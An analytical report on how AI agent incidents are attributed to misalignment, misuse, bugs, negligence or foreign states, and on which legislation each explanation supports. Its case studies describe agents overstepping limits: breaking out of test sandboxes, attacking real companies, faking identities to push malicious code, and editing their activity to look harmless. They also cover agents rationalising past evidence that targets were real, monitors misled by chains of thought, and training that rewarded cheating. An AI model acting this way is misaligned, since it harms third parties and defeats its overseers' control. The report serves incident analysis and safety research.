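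Such results do not give shares of blame that add up to 100 percent. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would remove about five-eighths of the harmful runs, and closing the internet connection would have kept all of them away from real systems. The two shares add up to more than 160 percent, and more data would not bring the total down to 100, because runs that needed both an open connection and that particular model are counted twice.

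Changing either the model or the harness changes the outcome, so neither alone is the cause. These experiments are useful for choosing what to fix, but they can't show that an incident was, say, 60 percent misalignment and 40 percent bug.

### Where classification schemes draw the line

Researchers who classify hundreds of incidents can't run experiments on each one. They need rules about what to record, and their rules differ.

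The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm that results, whatever the cause. Ezell and colleagues quote a companion definition under which an event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard rather than an incident.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides incidents by intent. The three intentional mechanisms are systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting.

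Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once. One of her examples is a voice-recognition program that a testing company used to catch cheats in an English exam for immigrants to the UK. It flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before a result became invalid, but reviewers still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled people's visas. Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight, but a program that worked properly would also have prevented the harm.

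In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. Another 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design, because she could not tell whether somebody had abused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. She describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, but treats incidents as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable default for counting, but it can put a careless company and an unlucky one in the same category.

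Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower distinction, dividing the possible triggers for losing control of advanced AI into misalignment and "pure malfunctions", meaning every malfunction that isn't misalignment. A trigger leads to loss of control only if society is already in a "state of vulnerability", where AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause it. This resembles Hart and Honoré's separation of causes from background conditions. But Stix and colleagues reverse the usual emphasis and concentrate on the background, such as a system's permissions, because they think researchers don't understand the models' own tendencies well enough. They add that pure malfunctions might happen even if somebody solved alignment.

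Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause in an incident instead of choosing one: system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent perceives, understands, decides or acts. The cognitive error comes last and arises from the other factors. The categories can overlap. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to put such a factor in whichever category best helps them find a fix.

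Even an incident that fits within one category may not have a single cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that its changes to training "had looked beneficial individually" but might have combined to push the model toward flattery. The changes were all system factors, and perhaps none would have caused the problem alone.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors, which required firmer rules. It classes an incident as misuse when somebody uses a system in a way that conflicts with its provider's stated purpose, even if the system works perfectly. Harm from errors, bias or design during normal use does not count as misuse. The misuser can be the organisation running the system, a user or an outside attacker, so the rule covers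 prompt injection.

They also assign each incident exactly one of 24 types of risk. When an incident could fit more than one type, they first consider who drove it. It belongs under malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and elsewhere if the system misbehaved on its own.

| Scheme | Main dividing line | Likely place of the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Whether harm occurred | An incident, whatever its cause |
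| Hoffmann | Whether anyone intended harm | Failure of human oversight, and perhaps AI failure |
| Stix and colleagues | Whether a malfunction is misalignment | Misalignment |
| Ezell and colleagues | Where each factor lies in the chain | All three kinds of factor |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Whether the use fitted the provider's purpose, and which one risk occurred | Not misuse; one of several risks from the AI system itself |

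Some of these placements are awkward. Hoffmann's "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, terms that poorly describe agents that skillfully broke into a company. Her attack category covers attacks *on* AI systems, not *by* them.

Under the rules of Allmendinger and colleagues, someone classifying the incident would have to choose between an AI pursuing its own goals, an AI with dangerous capabilities, an unreliable AI, and harm from several agents interacting. Each description is partly true. The choice would affect the study's results, because of the four, only unreliable AI falls under its broad category of "system failures".

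Good agreement between coders doesn't remove this problem. Two language models did most of the coding for Allmendinger and colleagues, and their agreement about the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but coders can also be consistent in applying a rule that discards three of an incident's four causes.

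### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

Some AI safety researchers think dividing incidents into accidents and misuse is harmful. David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to its use for existential risks, such as human extinction. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everybody for a large benefit to themselves. He called this risk structural and compared it to climate change.

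Many of the replies defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later worked on Google DeepMind's classification of risks, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. In his view, "structural" was the word that excused everyone. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to ask developers to be more careful while ignoring the incentives that discourage it.

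Steven Byrnes noted that the US presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. He also thought researchers need a way to distinguish an AI that does what its makers wanted from one that does what they never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that any warning about AI catastrophe is about bad people using it. Rob Bensinger opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" because he thought developers who don't feel reckless would decide the warning was not about them, and attention would move from the AI's properties to its makers' psychology. Another commenter, zeshen, compared AI to guns, saying that a fatal mix-up with a prop gun calls for better safety procedures, while a school shooting calls for different laws and security.

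These replies make a good case that an accident can be somebody's fault. They offer much less support for the idea that every disaster is either an accident or misuse, which Krueger said was his main target. Byrnes agreed with Krueger that some disasters are neither, and gave the example of a war in which each side's AI does roughly what its generals want and the crossfire kills everyone.

The Hugging Face break-in poses the same difficulty on a far smaller scale. OpenAI did not intend it, so "accident" is accurate in that sense, but the word misleadingly suggests that the company could not have foreseen the attack, when staff had an alert two weeks earlier.

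### Knowing who without knowing why

Incidents are harder to sort because investigators often don't know why an agent acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied AI agent incidents that organisations or victims documented between February and September 2026. They grouped the incidents into 16 entries and separately rated their confidence about who acted and why.

Confidence that an AI agent had carried out the actions was high in 13 of the 16 entries. Confidence about the reason for the actions was high in only one entry, medium in seven and low in eight.

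The exception was a set of economic experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. Researchers could change the conditions of these experiments and watch what happened. The Hugging Face break-in got a medium rating for its cause, with a note that the cause is contested. Anthropic's four incidents also got a medium rating. The company had revised its explanation of them, although nobody doubted whose models were responsible.

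The ratings depend partly on a strict standard. Lemieux and Abouzeid allow high confidence in a cause only when there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration, and most incidents have neither. The standard seems fair, because the alternative is often to trust a model's chain of thought or a company's account of its own conduct.

Their sample also excludes cases where a person directed the harm. The pattern might reverse in those cases, since it is usually clear why a thief stole something, even when nobody knows who the thief is. There is a hint of this in one entry, where an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. Lemieux and Abouzeid had low confidence about both who acted and why.

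*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* attributed 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 83.6 percent, to misaligned AI, using the term broadly to mean AI with traits that workers did not want. GPT-5 made the judgements from news reports, without any inside records. They included a counterfactual test of whether each incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait.

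Two researchers checked GPT-5's answers for 100 incidents and mostly agreed with them, but they relied on the same press coverage as GPT-5. Nobody had access to the systems or reran them, so the counterfactuals remain educated guesses.

Many causes can also pass the test. In one incident, a South African legal team made an urgent filing that included court cases invented by an AI tool. A more practical AI would have prevented this, but so would a lawyer who looked up the cases, and applying the same test to the lawyer would have pointed to human carelessness. The researchers acknowledge that their definition doesn't exclude other contributing factors. The 83.6 percent figure is therefore compatible with an equally high figure for negligence.

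The study's attribution of blame is even less reliable. It found that developers may have been responsible for 293 of 378 misaligned tasks, because developers in a survey preferred the trait that caused trouble. But those 197 developers were recruited for their general expertise in AI, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the makers of any particular system intended.

### The AI Security Institute's July runs

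The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests run under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran agents 122 times on two hacking challenges. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

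In the most serious case, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an agent researched the maintainers of a real software project and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Other agents sent malicious material to real people, left instructions for other automated systems to find, and posted public offers to collaborate with other agents. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who received a malicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

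The fake identities and the edited history make misalignment an obvious explanation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's finding of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The choice of model also seems to have mattered. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, though these figures are only suggestive because one run could contain several actions. In one respect, the case for misalignment is weaker than in the Hugging Face incident. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, whereas OpenAI's agents had clear limits and often wrote that they were exceeding them.

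There was also a bug: errors in some prompts left agents with no permitted way to complete their challenge. AISI found that these errors "do not fully explain" the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions did the same things. Misuse fits poorly because nobody at AISI wanted the agents to deceive anyone. There is also no sign of a foreign adversary.

Negligence is harder to dismiss. AISI chose to open the internet connection and switch off the filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. It stopped the tests and quarantined the systems once it noticed. It is debatable whether a reasonable tester would have set clearer limits first, particularly as OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before these runs began.

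The event may not qualify as an AI incident. Under the OECD's definitions, it looks more like a hazard because it caused no known harm, although the people the agents tried to deceive might disagree. The main reason it didn't get worse is that two strangers were careful, which had nothing to do with the agents, the prompts or the safeguards.

AISI's summary was that "the agent took these actions to complete the task it had been set". That sentence could be used to blame either AISI, which set the agents running and chose the conditions, or the agents, which came up with the fake identities. Published descriptions split the same way. Scientific American, in its headline, blamed agents that "went rogue", while the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

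## Who gains from each explanation, and which remedy does it support?

An explanation of an AI incident benefits the people it clears of blame, whether or not it is true. If a flaw in a software server caused the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI needed better patches. If OpenAI's training methods caused it, some members of Congress think the company should stop building more advanced models.

The last column of this table is an inference from people's interests. It doesn't show that anyone promoted an explanation out of self-interest, and someone who would benefit from an explanation may still be right.

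| Explanation | Who takes the blame | Who escapes it | Remedy that follows most easily | Who could gain money or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The model and its developer | Users, software suppliers and victims with weak security | Limits on development | Regulators and safety researchers |
| Misuse | A malicious user | The developer, if its product worked as designed | User screening, access controls and limits on open weights | Companies that sell access to closed models |
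| Bug | Whoever wrote or configured the faulty software | The people who trained the model | Patches and security spending | Security companies |
| Negligence | The company and its managers | Suppliers and careful competitors | Liability, fines and audits | Victims, their lawyers and auditors |
| Foreign adversary | A hostile state | The developer, which becomes a victim | Secrecy, export controls and faster domestic development | Security agencies and domestic AI companies |

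### Misalignment and limits on development

If a model did something its developer never intended, fixing one server or banning one user doesn't change the model. People who accept this explanation therefore tend to want controls on the models themselves. Two bills in the US Congress would give the government very different degrees of power over them.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down and report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown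 or shutdown. A company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

Most of the bill's definition of a covered incident describes misalignment, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The definition also includes any unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, so an ordinary bug could qualify.

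The Hugging Face break-in might not count under the bill, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this problem, and adds that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, while OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing".

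Lieu has still used such incidents to argue for the bill. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a news item on his office's website, he cites "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass it quickly. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the Democratic leadership in January.

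Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. In a press release three weeks earlier, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they described the July break-in and similar events as AI "escaping human control" and quoted messages from the agents, including "We should obey collective".

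*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would ban any system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that would be capable of destroying humanity or taking away its power. It would also impose a pause on developing systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and developers would then need a charter from it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

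This bill applies before any harm occurs, and it covers models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI used the main model in the July attack. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw current models, because its sponsors say those models can automate research. The break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents during a test, but much weaker evidence for banning every model that can speed up research.

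The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested that the next Congress take up a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI.

Either bill would give federal officials new authority over AI companies. The misalignment explanation also helps some private parties. Lemieux and Abouzeid call misalignment "the developer's word" and argue that it hides failures by software registries, platforms and victims. Critics in July had complained that blaming the model shielded OpenAI. Both complaints could be fair, since blaming a model can distract people from failures by its developer's managers and by people outside the company.

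### Misuse and control over access

Hugging Face's early guesses about which model the intruder used pointed to different remedies. If it was a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed, that would have supported stricter screening of customers. If it was an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, that would have supported limits on such models, because a developer can't cut off somebody who already has a copy.

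Such limits would help companies that sell access to closed models and hurt Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. The company therefore had a commercial reason to welcome the news that the agents belonged to OpenAI, although it had itself raised the possibility that they used an open model.

Screening customers would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It could still prevent other incidents, and the Kill Switch Act provides for it by requiring companies to be able to suspend any user whom they or the government consider likely to break the law or the terms of service. But the bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, which seems to leave out developers that only publish a model's weights.

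### Bugs and security spending

A bug is the easiest explanation to act on, because few people object to a patch. It is also convenient for a developer, because a patch does not require anyone to retrain or withdraw a model. OpenAI reported a flaw in the Artifactory server to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. After the break-in, OpenAI helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the repairs, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate OpenAI's main findings.

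Suppliers have a commercial interest in whether an incident is blamed on their platform or on a customer's application. A flaw in the platform could worry all of their customers, while an unprotected application is mainly its owner's problem. During the attack, agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Modal said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI's technical report supports this, since the application required no login and the agents stayed inside the customer's part of the system.

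### Negligence and the cost of carelessness

If OpenAI was negligent on 27 June, when its staff let the test continue despite an alert, the obvious remedies are to make such decisions expensive or to have outsiders check how companies make them. Victims could win compensation in court, and auditors would have more work. Competitors that had already paid for better precautions would also gain, because their rivals would have to catch up.

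Developers could also gain if the rules are mild and uniform. People who agree that companies should be careful can still disagree about whether Congress or the states should decide what that requires. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but a week later she had not published the new text.

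### A foreign adversary and the race to build AI

If officials blame a hostile state, the developer becomes a victim that the government should protect, and restricting the adversary's access to technology seems the natural remedy. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records a bipartisan Senate bill of this kind, on exports of "weaponizable" technology to high-risk actors. Its sponsors introduced it on 30 April, and it went to the Senate banking committee.

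Blaming a foreign adversary can also support building AI faster at home. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump, speaking in September, opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race in which the United States was leading China. After an attack by a foreign state, officials could present speed and secrecy as necessary for national survival, which political scientists call securitization. Security agencies would gain authority, and domestic developers would have a strong argument against restrictions.

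Concern about China can also support negotiating with it instead of racing it. In the same week, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". People who think a rival with dangerous AI would break any agreement have a reason to race, while those who think inspections could catch violations have a reason to seek them.

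### Several explanations in one report

OpenAI's technical report supports almost everyone, with separate chapters on lessons for security and alignment. The security chapter discusses unknown software flaws and indirect routes to the internet, and recommends several independent layers of protection. The alignment chapter discusses models that had learned to cheat.

The security chapter also warns of misuse, although nobody had misused the models in July. It predicts that outside attackers "will refine and distill" groups of hacking agents and use them deliberately against companies. It argues that organisations therefore need urgent upgrades and should use more AI in their own defence. This advice serves OpenAI's interests, because OpenAI sells AI. It could also be good advice, since the agents had taken over parts of a real company's systems within days. But the warning shifts attention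 from what OpenAI should have done to what other organisations should do now.

Negligence gets the least space in the report. Besides its concession about early signals, OpenAI mentions that it is still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents. A stronger admission could have helped anyone suing the company. Most of the evidence for negligence is in the chronology, which readers have to interpret for themselves.

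The report ends with a four-part plan of action. The explanations in the last column are an interpretation, since OpenAI does not label its fixes this way.

| Part of the plan | Example | Explanation it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines with no direct or indirect route to the internet. | Bug |
| Monitoring | Automated systems read chains of thought, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. | Misalignment and negligence |
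| Alignment | OpenAI sets thresholds for stepping in when misaligned behaviour appears during training. | Misalignment |
| Incident response | OpenAI centralises its response process. | Negligence |

One of the monitoring rules addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so a rule like this would have given the responders much less discretion to continue the test.

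None of the four parts is a general limit on building more capable models. OpenAI did stop all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also wrote, in a statement that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, that it doubts the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Supporters of either bill on development limits could quote that statement, but the technical report's remedies would let OpenAI continue development with better precautions.

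### Does the explanation determine the remedy?

People often have a remedy ready before an incident happens. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before the public learned of the intrusion, so the intrusion can't have inspired the bill, though it gave the sponsors a vivid example and a reason to hurry.

People who agree on the explanation can want different remedies. OpenAI called the models' behaviour misaligned and proposed its four-part plan. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, Cappelletti reports. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank's statement, accepts that advanced AI raises real questions but calls a ban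 "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical and economic progress.

Even a finding of misalignment could lead only to better sandboxes. Someone who would rather restrict a system's permissions than rely on its tendencies, as Stix and colleagues would, could accept all of OpenAI's alignment chapter and still spend the whole budget on containment.

Blaming negligence can also lead indirectly to alignment work. OpenAI found only after the break-in that training had rewarded agents for cheating, and a regulator might decide that a reasonable developer would have checked sooner. The regulator could then order the company to check for cheating during training and correct it.

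The same remedy can also fit more than one explanation. Export controls are usually justified by fear of a foreign rival, but Sanders and Casar, in their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, list them as a way to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Their bill would also prohibit AI from having the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is dangerous mainly because a person might misuse it.

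An explanation is more useful for ruling out remedies than for choosing one. Once OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source of the break-in, stricter customer checks were no longer a sensible response to it. The choice among the remaining remedies depends on other beliefs. Someone who thinks alignment will stay unsolved for years and capable agents will escape any sandbox has a strong reason to support a pause. Someone who trusts sandboxes, or distrusts the officials who would run a new department, can accept the same account of what happened in July and still oppose a pause.

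### Pairing diagnoses with remedies

Lemieux and Abouzeid tried to link explanations to remedies more systematically. They borrowed theories from criminology and the study of organisations, and looked for those whose structure matched the recorded incidents. They focused mainly on three groups of theories, each of which already came with a remedy.

In routine activity theory, crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory takes the supply of offenders as given, so it doesn't need to explain their motives. The remedy is containment by people who control the offender, the setting or the target. For the July break-in, these would be OpenAI's researchers, the staff who ran its network and Hugging Face's security team. One advantage is that nobody has to settle whether the agents wanted answers or information about the scorer. The known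 weakness is displacement, in which offenders blocked from one route find another, as the agents did within two days of OpenAI's repairs.

Theories of organisational deviance and safety science describe how institutions get used to warning signs. A team sees something odd, nothing terrible follows, and the oddity starts to seem normal. Lemieux and Abouzeid pair this diagnosis with better escalation of warnings and with "safeguard parity", which presumably means testing models with protections closer to those in products. OpenAI's handling of the message board in May and June fits the diagnosis well. Full parity would be difficult in tests like ExploitGym, though, because developers turn some safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

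Strain theory, proposed by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1938, holds that people invent improper methods when a society stresses a goal but blocks the legitimate ways to reach it. It supports setting feasible goals, guarding against improper methods and providing "sanctioned exits", such as a permitted way for an agent to report that its task is impossible. The AISI tests suggest that feasible tasks would not be enough, because some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved.

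Lemieux and Abouzeid present these pairings as plausible but do not claim to have tested them as causes. They think deviance arises from failures to enforce constraints "rather than from an inherent property of the agent". When Anthropic reran its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, which counts against a strong version of that view. A developer that followed only these three remedies could overlook the benefit of training a better model.

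They also separate responsibility for preventing the next incident from blame for the last one. Hugging Face could change its alert settings so that a similar attack pages the on-call team, and doing so would not mean admitting that the July break-in was its fault.

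## When do organisations blame a bug, the user or the tool?

Blaming a bug, a user or a tool makes an incident look ordinary, which it often is. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic mainly blamed a badly configured test for its security incidents. On 9 September, it concluded that its models had also behaved badly.

### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had turned up three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between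 Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the exercise was itself an instruction to attack, and that designers often add realistic details, so a model could mistake a real website for part of the exercise. The models had stuck to their assigned task, and one, an internal research model, had stopped when it concluded that its target was real. They had also used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

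But according to the same report, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It needed an email address to register with PyPI and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to find money to buy a number. Anthropic conceded that a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

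The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet. It explains the attacks only if the models really believed that what they found there was a simulation or an authorised target, and in July the main evidence for that belief was their own chains of thought. By 31 August Anthropic had partly changed its explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the company's own incidents and the one at AISI to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues".

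### What the September tests showed

For its reassessment, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 percent of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, but hardly ever did so while pursuing the flag.

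The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later. Evidence that the internet was real grew over that period, so an honest investigator would have become more worried.

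If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent, which is the strongest evidence against the July explanation.

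The model's beliefs still had some effect on its behaviour. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when placed three turns earlier.

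The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was mostly luck. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in 5.5 percent of replays. Anthropic could not tell whether it would have stopped later.

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 best, since it recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of continuations in which it accessed the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it only read data. A blunter note from the operator cut the share to zero. Clearer instructions might well have prevented this incident. But Opus 4.7 had almost never considered whether it had permission, and when researchers pressed it on who had given permission, it always admitted that its actions were not allowed.

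Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

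Some of the new evidence is weak. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. AI models also graded most of the outputs, and people could not check them all. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are more reliable, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects the scores of both.

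Lemieux and Abouzeid write that "attribution never changed; only the causal explanation did." The transcripts recorded each model's commands, so anyone reading them could tell who had acted. Finding out why required rerunning the models with altered evidence, which took weeks. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the quickest evidence to read was the models' own explanations of their actions. Those explanations also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 percent when researchers removed it.

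### A training decision behind the incident

The reassessment also uncovered a training decision that would have been missed if the explanation had stopped at the internet connection. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that were legitimately blocked, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation.

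Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. A version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose averaged 4.1. A critic could call the decision negligent, but Anthropic could answer that it had little evidence at the time that the tasks worked, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

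### Grok's changed instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed changed instructions for outbursts by its chatbot Grok in 2025. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts and to set up round-the-clock monitoring.

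Outsiders could check part of xAI's explanation. Grok's replies were public, and they changed abruptly and then changed back, which fits an altered prompt much better than retraining. But outsiders could not see the log of changes, and xAI did not name the person responsible or say whether anyone senior had known. The explanation was also less reassuring because xAI had given a similar one in February, when it blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Even if both explanations were true, xAI had a management problem, because its staff had twice been able to change a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

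On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and, according to xAI, had nothing to do with the underlying language model. It made Grok echo users' extremist posts, partly by instructing it to be blunt, to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

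By then xAI was publishing its prompts, so outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted this line on 8 July. They could not inspect the code update that xAI blamed. That update may well have activated the harmful instructions, but somebody had written them deliberately. Grok's training would also have been a cause if other models given the same instructions and posts had declined to praise Hitler.

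### An agent and its anonymous operator

Everyone knew which company ran the system in the Grok cases, but the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post early in 2026 had an anonymous operator. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machines, so no company had a full record of the operator's instructions.

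The operator later called the project a social experiment and denied telling the agent to write the post. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down.

If the operator ordered the post, this was misuse. If the operator's denial is true, the operator could still have been careless in using the personality file, and the model's developer would have to explain why a rejected contribution led to a personal attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid seem right to have low confidence about who acted, because the main witness is anonymous and has a reason to blame the agent.

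Researchers could test whether the agent would attack on its own by giving it the same personality file and the same rejection many times and counting the attacks. They would first have to find out which model wrote the post, because the operator reported switching between models from several companies. Even a high count would show only that the agent could have acted alone. Whether or not it did, the operator had let it publish under its own name with little supervision.

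### Blaming the tool for a military error

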